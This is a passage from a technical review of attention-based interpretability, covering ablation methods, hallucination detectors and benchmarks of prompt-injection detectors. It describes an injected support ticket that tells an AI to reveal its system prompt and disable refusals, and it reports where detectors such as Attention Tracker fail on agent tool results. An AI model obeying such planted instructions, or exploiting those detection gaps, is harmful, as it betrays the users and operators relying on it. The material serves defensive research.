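The reverse can happen when value vectors are alike. If every token a head can attend to has nearly the same value vector, say of length 5, shuffling the weights barely changes the head's output, while zeroing the head removes a vector of length 5. Wiegreffe and Pinter's news classifier is a real example. It worked about as well with equal weights, but the attention layer was its only source of information about the article, so removing that layer's output would have made its predictions no better than guesses.

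Activation patching can test attention weights and value vectors separately. Researchers can copy only the weights from one run into another, or only the value vectors. If copying the weights alone makes the assistant obey the injected command, where the head attends is part of the cause. If only copying the value vectors has this effect, the heatmap could look the same in both runs.

### What to put in place of a head's output

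Zeroing a head's output can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Suppose a head always adds 5 units east, and also adds 0.2 units north when a page contains a command and 0.2 south when it does not. Later layers adapted to the constant eastward vector during training. Zeroing the head removes both that vector and the command signal, so either loss could cause a failure. A head that attends to a broadcast sink may behave this way.

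Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part. If half the pages contain a command, the average is 5 units east, and the ablation removes only the 0.2 units that carry the signal. But the average may be a vector that no real prompt produces, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out. Copying the output from another prompt avoids this problem, but the inserted vector may conflict with the rest of the run. The head's output could then indicate that there is no command while every other component carries information about one.

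Researchers who use attention knockout must similarly choose whether to rescale the remaining weights. Serrano and Smith rescaled them because the classifier had never received an average shrunk toward zero. In a transformer with sinks, rescaling can make an idle head active, as in the web-page example. Without rescaling, the head loses only the vectors from the blocked tokens. Researchers who report a knockout should therefore say whether the remaining weights were rescaled.

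### Compensation between heads

Even a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading result if other heads carry the same information. Suppose two heads each carry the information that a page contains a command, and the model needs only one of them. Removing one head has no effect, but restoring one in a run where neither carries the information restores the whole behaviour. If the model needs both heads, removing one breaks the behaviour and restoring only one does nothing.

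Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the difference between the two tests as

effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The behaviour is scored as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. If two heads are interchangeable, removing one has an effect of 0 and restoring one has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. If both heads are required for the behaviour, removing one has an effect of 1 and restoring one has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 = +1.

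One experiment measured interactions in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability in the smallest GPT-2 model to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these, the name mover heads, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. The altered prompts contained three different names, so none was repeated. The outcome was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

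Restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Removing the same head lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would badly underestimate this head's effect.

Removing groups of heads gave an even stranger result.

| Heads removed | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
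| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing the 26 circuit heads alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If effects added up, removing every head would have lowered the difference by 6.19. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit works but push the model toward the wrong name when it does not.

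Some heads act as backups. After the name movers were gone, the effect of removing head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Yet three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Similar behaviour is therefore not enough to show that one head compensates for another.

Interactions also depend on the choice of prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

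|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_head‖ × ‖δ_rest‖ × C.

δ_head is the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_rest is the difference in everything that bypasses the head. C measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. When the prompts differ by one small detail, δ_head and δ_rest are both small. For prompts that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2's heads by removal and by restoration gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.996). For the sentences with three different names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

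Nearly identical prompts do not solve the problem, because patching can only detect what differs between them. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, it still repeated a name, and removal ranked all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, outside the top 26. When the altered prompt used three different names, one of those heads ranked second.

### A stress test outside language

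Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested similar claims in biology, where researchers can check them against laboratory experiments. The study covers 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests of scGPT and Geneformer, transformers that treat the genes active in a cell much as a language model treats words. Researchers have used attention from one gene to another as evidence that one regulates the other.

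Here too, the effects of patching components one at a time often did not add up to the total effect of an intervention. Kendiukhov found a gap larger than measurement error could explain in 10 of 16 comparisons. The median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect. Even under the mildest assumptions about this bias, Kendiukhov could confirm the order of only 6.7% of component pairs, so most of a ranking based on single patches could be wrong.

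Kendiukhov also tested whether attention predicts which genes change their activity after researchers silence another gene. In one line of human cells, the weights of Geneformer's layer 13 gave an AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 from simple correlations between genes. The variance of each gene's activity, which requires no model, gave 0.881. A classifier with three such measures reached 0.895, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. The attention weights contained some biological information, but they added nothing useful to this prediction.

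To test causation, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known gene regulation, then zeroed the best-matching ones. Zeroing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads caused no statistically significant drop in AUROC, which stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Giving the best-matching heads uniform attention also made almost no difference. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that best match known biology are less important than random heads.

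The outcome measure could also explain these results. The study appears to calculate the AUROC after each ablation from attention weights, and the baseline of 0.704 is the score for layer 13. If the later scores also come from layer 13, removing a component in a later layer cannot change them. Consistent with this, the score stayed exactly the same after removing every head in layer 14, and after removing the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, which act after layer 13's attention. Removing a feed-forward network in layer 8 lowered the score.

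Attention in late layers matched the regulation database best, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come after layer 13, while the random heads come from all layers. The top-ranked heads may therefore seem dispensable partly because of their position. Removing them still changed the model's final output scores 23 times as much as removing random heads. The comparison with simple gene measures does not have this problem with head position and is the study's stronger evidence against using attention to infer regulation.

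### Heads with several functions

A head may also do different things on different texts, so conclusions about it from an experiment on one task can be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across many kinds of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine a head in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model that earlier work had linked to measuring line length. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".

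Such a head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions. Ablating it while the model formats a table would measure only its effect on line breaks. If the same ablation made a history essay worse, the cause might be the loss of the head's function for years or for long words. Even a correctly identified function can be narrower than it seems. Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence and found that the head attended strongly within a year only if it was from 1000 to 1986.

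Researchers had described another head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including labels in a classification task and speakers in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single broad function. A head that researchers name after a safety failure could likewise have a much more general function.

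### Why a head attends and what it moves

HeadVis separates the reason for an attention weight from the information the head transfers. It uses features, directions in a model's activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts. If the residual stream of token i is approximately a sum of features fₘ, and that of token j a sum of features gₙ, the attention score splits into pairs:

sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₘ Σₙ (fₘWQ · gₙWK) / √d.

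Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. A similar calculation with WV and WO shows which features the head moves.

In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score paired a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head attended because of the rhyme, but the information it passed on made a new line break more likely. On a heatmap, the same weight could look like attention to meaningless punctuation.

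In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". This head tends to attend between places that do not belong together, and an earlier head had already moved information about Zambia to "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. The word mattered because of the information the model had stored there, which readers could not see from the text alone.

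This method considers one pair of tokens at a time, so it can miss competition between tokens for attention. If an instruction loses attention weight only because a sink's score has risen, the instruction's attribution will not change.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a model to reproduce an attention layer with 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When each feature could use only one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A separate experiment suggested that some representations also extend across layers. If so, ablating one head would remove only part of a function.

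Jermyn and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe these results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues still suspect that some functions are spread across heads, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Both teams can often explain what information a head moves more easily than why it attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues call the second problem their biggest remaining question. When they tried to break attention scores into simple features, a relatively small number of features for continuing repeated patterns accounted for nearly all of the scores.

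### Controls for a causal claim

If researchers claim that ten heads make a model follow commands hidden in web pages, they need to show that removing those heads reduces this behavior more than removing ten others does. Random heads are a useful comparison only if they come from similar layers and have outputs of similar magnitude. Otherwise, the experiment may mainly compare heads in early layers with heads in late ones, as Kendiukhov's may have done, or active heads with inactive ones.

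The researchers should also try several interventions. If obedience falls when they zero the heads but not when they substitute the heads' average outputs, the model may have needed a constant vector rather than information about the command. Taking the heads' outputs from a run where the model obeys and inserting them into one where it ignores the command tests whether they can produce obedience, which removal alone cannot show. Ablating the ten heads separately and together shows whether they interact. A null result is weak evidence unless the researchers confirm that the intervention changed the model's internal activations.

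Researchers should choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will seem important by chance. Even a careful split within one dataset may not be enough. Kendiukhov used cross-validation to choose layer 15 of Geneformer, where attention predicted the effects of silencing genes slightly better than correlation did, but correlation was better in experiments that activated genes. For prompt injection, the test set should include new kinds of commands and pages, not just new examples of the old ones.

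Finally, the researchers should measure how often the model carries out the hidden command in the text it generates or the actions it takes, because an attention score or the probability of one word may change without changing that rate. They must also check that the model can still summarize harmless pages, since a model that produces only gibberish will not carry out hidden commands either.

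## Benchmark tests of hallucination detectors that read attention

A hallucination detector only has to predict which answers are wrong, so it does not have to pass causal tests like these. Researchers build most attention-based detectors by collecting a model's answers, labeling each one as correct or hallucinated, and computing a few numbers from every head's weights. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. These detectors do much better than guessing on data similar to their training data. It is less clear what they detect, because their scores also depend on attention sinks, the length of the text and perhaps the difficulty of the question.

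"Hallucination" has two meanings in this work. In summarization, it means a statement that the supplied text does not support. In question answering without a supporting text, it usually means any wrong answer, including an arithmetic error.

### From attention weights to a score

Lookback Lens, the detector by Chuang and colleagues, uses the lookback ratio, which is high when an attention head gives more weight per token to the supplied text than to the generated text. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer before giving it to the classifier. A later paper, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, puts the generated text in the numerator, which reverses the ratio's meaning.

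Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, studied factual questions asked without a supporting text, such as what year a basketball player was born. They call the player's name a constraint because the right answer has to fit it. Just before the model answers, their detector, SAT Probe, records the largest attention weight that each head gives to any token of the name.

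SinkProbe, the detector that *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals* introduces, measures how much attention tokens receive. Its sink score for token i is the average that Gu and colleagues used:

sᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + a_Tᵢ) / (T − i + 1),

where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together. (The paper has T − i in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero at the last token.) For each head, SinkProbe sorts these scores and passes the k highest to the classifier, without recording which tokens they belong to.

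van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head's weights are from an even spread. The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is simply

divergence = log T − H,

where H is the entropy of the weights and T is now the number of tokens that the head can attend to. It is zero when all tokens have equal weight and reaches log T when one token has everything. The detector averages it over the tokens of the answer.

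*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logistic regression with a larger neural network. The network treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them, and its output doesn't depend on the order in which the heads within a layer are listed. LEMON also uses the probability the language model gave each token it wrote.

### What a first-token sink does to the scores

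A sink at the first token can raise the lookback ratio. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, 6% to the rest of a 400-token prompt and 4% to the 20 tokens generated so far. The mean weights are 0.0024 for the prompt and 0.002 for the generated text, so the ratio is 0.55 and the head looks fairly balanced. Without the first token, the prompt's mean falls to 0.00015 and the ratio to 0.07, which shows that the head favours the generated text over the rest of the prompt.

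TOHA, an alternative to SinkProbe, has the same weakness. It turns each attention weight a into a distance, 1 − a, and adds up the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt. An answer token that gives 90% of its attention to the first token is 0.1 away from the prompt, so an idle head can seem well grounded in the source. LEMON merges all prompt tokens into a single point before analyzing an answer, so it also mixes attention to the sink with attention to the source.

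The SinkProbe paper argues that several older detectors work because they partly measure sinks. One of them, LLM-Check, uses the log-determinant of the attention matrix. The matrix is triangular because tokens cannot attend to later ones, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Here those entries are the weights that tokens give themselves, so

log-determinant / T = (log a₁₁ + log a₂₂ + … + log a_TT) / T.

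The log-determinant measures each token's attention to itself, so stronger sinks tend to lower it. If a sink receives 90% of a token's attention, at most 10% is left for the token itself, and its term is at most log 0.1, or −2.3. The same limit applies if the 90% goes to a relevant sentence in the source, so a low score can have causes other than sinks.

The connection is closer for a detector based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a network is connected. The detector computes D − A, where A is the attention matrix and D has the average attention that each token receives on its diagonal. This matrix is triangular too, so its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

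eigenvalueᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ.

Each eigenvalue is a sink score minus the token's attention to itself. A detector that keeps the largest eigenvalues is therefore very similar to SinkProbe, although the two were developed for different reasons.

These derivations explain why the detectors have similar scores. They do not imply that sinks cause hallucinations, and a token with a fairly high sink score need not be a sink. In 22 of 28 tests, SinkProbe did best with 50 or 100 scores per head, enough to cover most of the tokens in a short text, but the paper reports nearly equal results with far fewer scores.

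### Accuracy against rival detectors

The SinkProbe tests covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Five of the seven datasets contain factual or reading questions, and the other two contain mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 compared most of the answers with reference answers, and a program checked one of the mathematics sets.

SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it scored highest in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. In those 23, its median improvement over the next-best detector was 1.1%, and only two improvements exceeded 2%. With Llama-3.2-3B on HaluEvalQA, a set of factual questions, SinkProbe scored 0.847 and TOHA scored 0.846. SinkProbe trailed by the most on a mathematics set, where it scored 0.757 and a classifier trained on log-determinants scored 0.809.

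The reported figures also use the best of nine values of k for each combination. The Laplacian detector had a similar choice, but Lookback Lens and TOHA did not, and picking the best of nine results could easily produce a lead of 1%. The comparison includes only detectors that read attention, so it cannot show whether attention is a better signal of hallucination than the model's other internals or its output.

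In one such comparison, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions using supplied documents, then used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated phrases. They trained each classifier on one task and tested it on the other. In an easier version of the test, they gave the classifier the start and end of each marked or unmarked span. In a harder version, it had to classify every run of eight tokens.

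| AUROC | Summaries, known spans | Questions, known spans | Summaries, eight tokens | Questions, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Residual stream at layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Existing entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The entailment model takes only text as input and predicts whether one passage supports another. Lookback ratios clearly beat both the entailment model and the residual stream in the harder test, and were about as good as the residual stream when the spans were known.

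Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared attention with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. They tested three Llama-2 models on seven sets of questions with a single constraint. Confidence was the better predictor in 14 of these 21 cases and attention in 6. The table shows the AUROC for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B.

| Question | Confidence | Attention weights | Weighted value norms | Popularity |
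|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Team's year of founding | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Film's director | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Song's performer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 | not available |
| Organization's headquarters | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | not available |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not available |

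A classifier that used both confidence and attention usually did best, so attention contains some information that confidence lacks.

van Dijk's attention divergence had an AUROC of between 0.77 and 0.95 for three models on four datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it scored 0.78 with Mistral-7B. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, scored 0.70, but van Dijk took that figure from another paper instead of running both methods on the same answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a published classifier that reads hidden states had a slightly higher score than attention divergence, 0.850 against 0.835.

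### Whether value vectors improve detection

*Attention Satisfies* uses "attention" for two measures. The plots that introduce its main finding show the weighted value norm, which is larger when Llama-2 answers correctly. But the main version of SAT Probe uses raw attention weights, and a variant uses the norms.

Using the norms instead of the weights made little difference. On questions with one constraint, the norms had a higher AUROC in 8 of 21 cases and a lower one in 2, and the rest were tied to two decimal places. On questions with two constraints, such as a book by a given author from a given period, the weights had the higher AUROC in 7 of 9 cases.

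Two features of SAT Probe probably explain why value vectors matter so little here. It uses only the constraint tokens, which excludes the opening token, where weights and norms disagree most. It also rescales each head's numbers and gives each head its own coefficient, which cancels any overall difference in value vector length between heads. Raw weights can therefore be adequate for prediction even though they are a poor measure of what a head adds to the residual stream.

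The abstract of the SinkProbe paper makes a stronger claim, that the classifier relies more on sinks whose value vectors are long. As evidence, the researchers measured the length of the attention output in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B at the tokens that most influenced the classifier, and compared hallucinated answers with correct ones. On two datasets, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the classifier's coefficients were also large. The paper calls the finding correlational and notes that some layers do not fit the pattern.

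The length of a head's attention output only indirectly indicates the length of a sink's value vector. A longer output could mean that a broadcast sink supplies a long vector, or that the head gives less weight to a no-op sink and more to other tokens, whose vectors are longer. Comparing the sinks' own value vectors in wrong and right answers would distinguish these cases.

### Answer length and question difficulty

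Sink scores shrink as a text grows, although the SinkProbe paper describes its features as independent of text length. For a head that spreads its attention evenly, the highest sink score falls from 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens to 0.0075 in one of 1,000. Attention divergence rises over the same range, from 3.8 to 5.9, for a head that keeps 90% of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly. A classifier could use either change to recognize long answers, which may be wrong more often.

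van Dijk checked this for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for identifying correct answers, which van Dijk treats as a weak reverse correlation. A classifier can reverse the sign, however, and shortness would then identify correct answers with an AUROC of 0.64. Attention divergence reached about 0.84, so length cannot explain all of its success. To find out how much attention adds, one would have to compare a classifier that has only the length with one that has both.

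The known spans in the Lookback Lens test have a similar problem. The hallucinated spans are individual phrases. The other spans are everything before the first such phrase, everything after the last one, or a whole answer without hallucinations, so the two groups differ in length and position as well as accuracy. The lookback ratio depends on position. If the head in the earlier example still gave 4% of its attention to generated text after 100 tokens instead of 20, its ratio would rise from 0.55 to 0.86. Using runs of eight tokens removes the difference in length, which may be one reason the scores fell so far. Another, according to Chuang and colleagues, is that a run can contain both hallucinated and supported words.

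Question difficulty is harder to rule out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the popularity of a player or film by counting the links on its page in Wikidata, a public database. The models answered more accurately about popular subjects, and attention to a player's name predicted the player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Low attention to a name may therefore indicate that the person is obscure. Attention weights predicted errors better than popularity did in all 12 comparisons, but the number of links is only a rough measure of how much text about someone was in a model's training data.

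In another of van Dijk's experiments, attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. Much of the signal must therefore come from the question or how the model processes it, rather than from attention going wrong during the answer.

### New questions and new models

Lookback Lens worked on a task it had not been trained on, but other detectors have had easier tests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one version of SAT Probe on all seven kinds of single-constraint question, and it did nearly as well as versions trained separately on each kind. Training covered every kind of question in the test, so this result does not show that the detector would work on a new kind. Van Dijk trained and tested within each dataset, and proposes training on one and testing on another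 as future work.

The heads that van Dijk's classifier selected varied between datasets. None appeared in all four, although one head in the last layer of Mistral-7B appeared in three. The selection method exaggerates such differences because it tends to keep one of several similar heads and drop the others. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's input, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.858 to 0.872. Other heads evidently provided the same information.

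Moving a detector to another model is harder, because head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their output projections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Asked to describe a restaurant, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the data listed it as closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads with the same number correlated at only 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07.

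Chuang and colleagues applied a detector trained on the 7B model to Llama-2-13B-Chat by running the larger model on text from the 7B model and fitting a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. With this map, the 7B detector had an AUROC of 0.735 on the larger model's summaries and 0.782 on its answers. A detector trained on the larger model itself had 0.840 and 0.843. The two models belong to the same family, which may have made the transfer easier.

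Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran a harder test with six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each detector on five models and tested it on the sixth, using three tasks that required the model to rely on supplied text.

| Detector | Mean AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios after matching the heads | 0.571 |
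| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON without attention | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback ratios were almost useless without a way to match the heads. LEMON did best, which suggests that models share some attention patterns that accompany hallucination, though in different heads. But LEMON did nearly as well with only token probabilities as with only attention, so attention accounts for just part of its success. LEMON also transferred to new questions and new models, with a mean AUROC of 0.677 over ten small test sets, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities.

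### From detection to explanation

The coefficients of the Lookback Lens detector only partly fit its usual explanation, that a model hallucinates when it stops attending to the source. A higher lookback ratio made the classifier more likely to call a statement accurate for some heads and less likely for others. When Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on questions and tested it on summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754, and the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744. Choosing the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.828. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads with negative coefficients keep an answer consistent with itself, but they leave testing this to later work.

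van Dijk offers two explanations that predict opposite results. The introduction links reliable knowledge to concentrated attention and uncertainty to diffuse attention, while the methods section attributes hallucination to attention that is highly concentrated on misleading tokens. Almost any difference between right and wrong answers would fit one of them. van Dijk also concludes that the signal is concentrated on factual words such as names, because names made up 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence on TriviaQA. But these were the top 1% of 1,445 words, or only about 15, and names made up 67% of all the words.

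Attention could also predict an error without contributing to it. Suppose a model never learned when an obscure player was born. A head that normally retrieves birth years might give the player's name little weight because nothing at that position matches its query. The model then gives a wrong year, and the detector correctly flags it. Forcing the head to attend to the name would not help, since the name's value vector does not contain the year. If the model had learned the year but the head failed to retrieve it, the attention weight could be equally low, yet the same intervention might correct the answer.

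None of the five detector studies changed the heads that its detector flagged. Van Dijk deleted numbers from the classifier's input but did not change the language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose steering attention to the constraints as future work, and the SinkProbe paper proposes ablating heads.

Chuang and colleagues reduced hallucination by using their detector to choose between drafts. The model wrote eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, the detector picked the one it rated most accurate, and the process repeated. On 1,000 news summaries, the share without hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. In the same procedure, an entailment model that used only the text raised it to 59.0%, although it had far more training data. The benefit therefore comes from rating the drafts well, whether or not the detector uses attention. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use LEMON to stop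 an answer once a hallucination seems likely, which also leaves the model's attention unchanged.

A direct test would need only a few heads. For Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics problems, a sparse version of SinkProbe kept only 38 of its 6,720 sink scores. Researchers could ablate the heads behind those scores, then ablate other heads from the same layers whose outputs have similar length, and count the wrong answers in each case.

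## Benchmark tests of prompt-injection detectors that read attention

A prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) gave a model a support ticket to summarize. The ticket included, below the contact details, an instruction for any AI processing it to reveal its hidden system prompt and disable its refusals. Researchers also call such planted text a prompt injection even if the model doesn't obey it. Some researchers include direct injections, in which a user's message contradicts the operator's rules.

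A detector can detect planted instructions or predict which ones the model will obey. Hung and colleagues built Attention Tracker to detect planted instructions, but they explain why it works in terms of whether the model obeys them. Four later studies have tested the detector on other data, with very different results.

### How Attention Tracker works

In some heads, the last token of the prompt gives much of its attention to the user's instruction when the accompanying text is harmless, and less when that text contains an injection. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with the instruction to say a random word. They then made an attack version of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

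normal mean − 4 × normal SD > attack mean + 4 × attack SD,

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.80 on normal text (SD 0.03) and 0.40 under attack (SD 0.05). The two sides are 0.68 and 0.60, so the head qualifies. With an SD of 0.08 under attack, the right side would be 0.72 and the head would fail.

Few heads pass this test. In Llama-3-8B, roughly three of the 1,024 heads (about 0.3%) did. The focus score is the selected heads' average attention to the instruction. The detector reports an injection when this score falls below a chosen threshold.

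Hung and colleagues tested five models on two sets of short prompts. AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset, a collection of single messages, and at least 0.99 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which inserts commands into simple language tasks such as spam detection. Using all of Llama-3-8B's attention heads instead of the selected ones lowered its AUROC on deepset from 0.986 to 0.821.

The deepset messages come without a user instruction, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" before each one. They also tried other openings with a Qwen2 model, and the AUROC was 0.965 with "today is tuesday" and 0.967 with "asfdsasd". Neither opening gives the model a task to abandon. The injections evidently drew attention away from whatever came before them, which helps detection but isn't evidence that the model had stopped following an instruction.

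### Which tokens the focus score counts

The paper by Hung and colleagues defines a head's score as the sum of its attention to the instruction. However, Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code uses a ratio:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data).

Here "data" means the document or message that accompanies the instruction. Unlike the sum, the ratio stays the same when a sink takes attention from both spans in proportion, as in the earlier four-token example. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio in its detector because it leaves out the attention that goes directly to the tokens that format the prompt.

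This works only if the sink is outside both spans. In *create app*, johnson906 posted the code for an online demonstration of Attention Tracker. The code starts the instruction span at position 3 for Qwen2, 5 for Llama 3 and 1 for Phi-3, counting from 0, and ends the data span before the closing template tokens. Both spans therefore exclude the first token, which is usually the sink, and are meant to exclude the template tokens too.

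Kawasaki and Lee found an error in the original code that misaligned the spans. For several models, including Phi-3, the code added a second opening marker, which shifted every later token by one position. In Phi-3, the duplicate would be at position 1, where the demonstration's instruction span begins, so the code could have counted a likely sink as part of the instruction. They corrected the error before running their own tests.

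The ratio does not remove every effect of sinks. A comma or line break inside a long tool result may be a sink, and the detector would count attention to it as attention to the data. The ratio also does not reflect how much attention the two spans receive together, so a head that barely attends to either span can count as much in the average as one that attends to them strongly.

Length also affects the focus score, because each span's attention is the sum of its tokens' weights. If every token received the same weight, a 20-token instruction would have a focus score of 0.5 beside 20 tokens of data and about 0.01 beside 2,000. Hung and colleagues found that adding data lowered the score much less than this in Llama 3, but they did not test the results that agents get from calling tools.

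### The re-test on agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested the same five models: Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept the deepset dataset and added three others. AgentDojo contains commands hidden in the tool results that an agent reads while it handles a bank account or a Slack workspace. InjecAgent covers a wider range of tools, and LLMail-Inject contains emails that competitors wrote to attack a simulated email assistant.

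The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. AttnDA is a learned classifier that Kawasaki and Lee built from the same focus scores. Both methods learned from the synthetic sentences for the first two columns of results, and from part of the dataset they were tested on for the last two.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
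|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The original result held on short prompts, but on AgentDojo the detector averaged 0.57, little better than guessing. That average includes 0.83 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. With Qwen, the detector ranked harmless cases as more suspicious than attacks more often than not.

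The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 samples, because longer tasks did not fit in the researchers' GPU memory. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases. LLMail-Inject had no harmless emails, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the injections from the attack emails, and they warn against treating the result as realistic. The large gap between deepset and AgentDojo is good evidence that the detector's performance varies between datasets, but 0.57 is a rough estimate of its performance on agents. The security company HiddenLayer sponsored the study, and Kawasaki lists a HiddenLayer address.

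A high AUROC also does not guarantee a usable threshold. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Attention Tracker with a threshold on eight kinds of application. It missed 49% to 95% of direct injections and 1% to 49% of injections in tool responses. In the direct-injection tests, it raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless cases, so a different threshold might have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

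### Heads that shift toward the instruction

Attention Tracker assumes that an injection lowers a head's focus on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee checked this in Qwen2-1.5B by comparing each head's average focus on the instruction in attacks and in harmless cases. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads focused more on the instruction under attack, contrary to the assumption. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, focus fell in nearly all heads.

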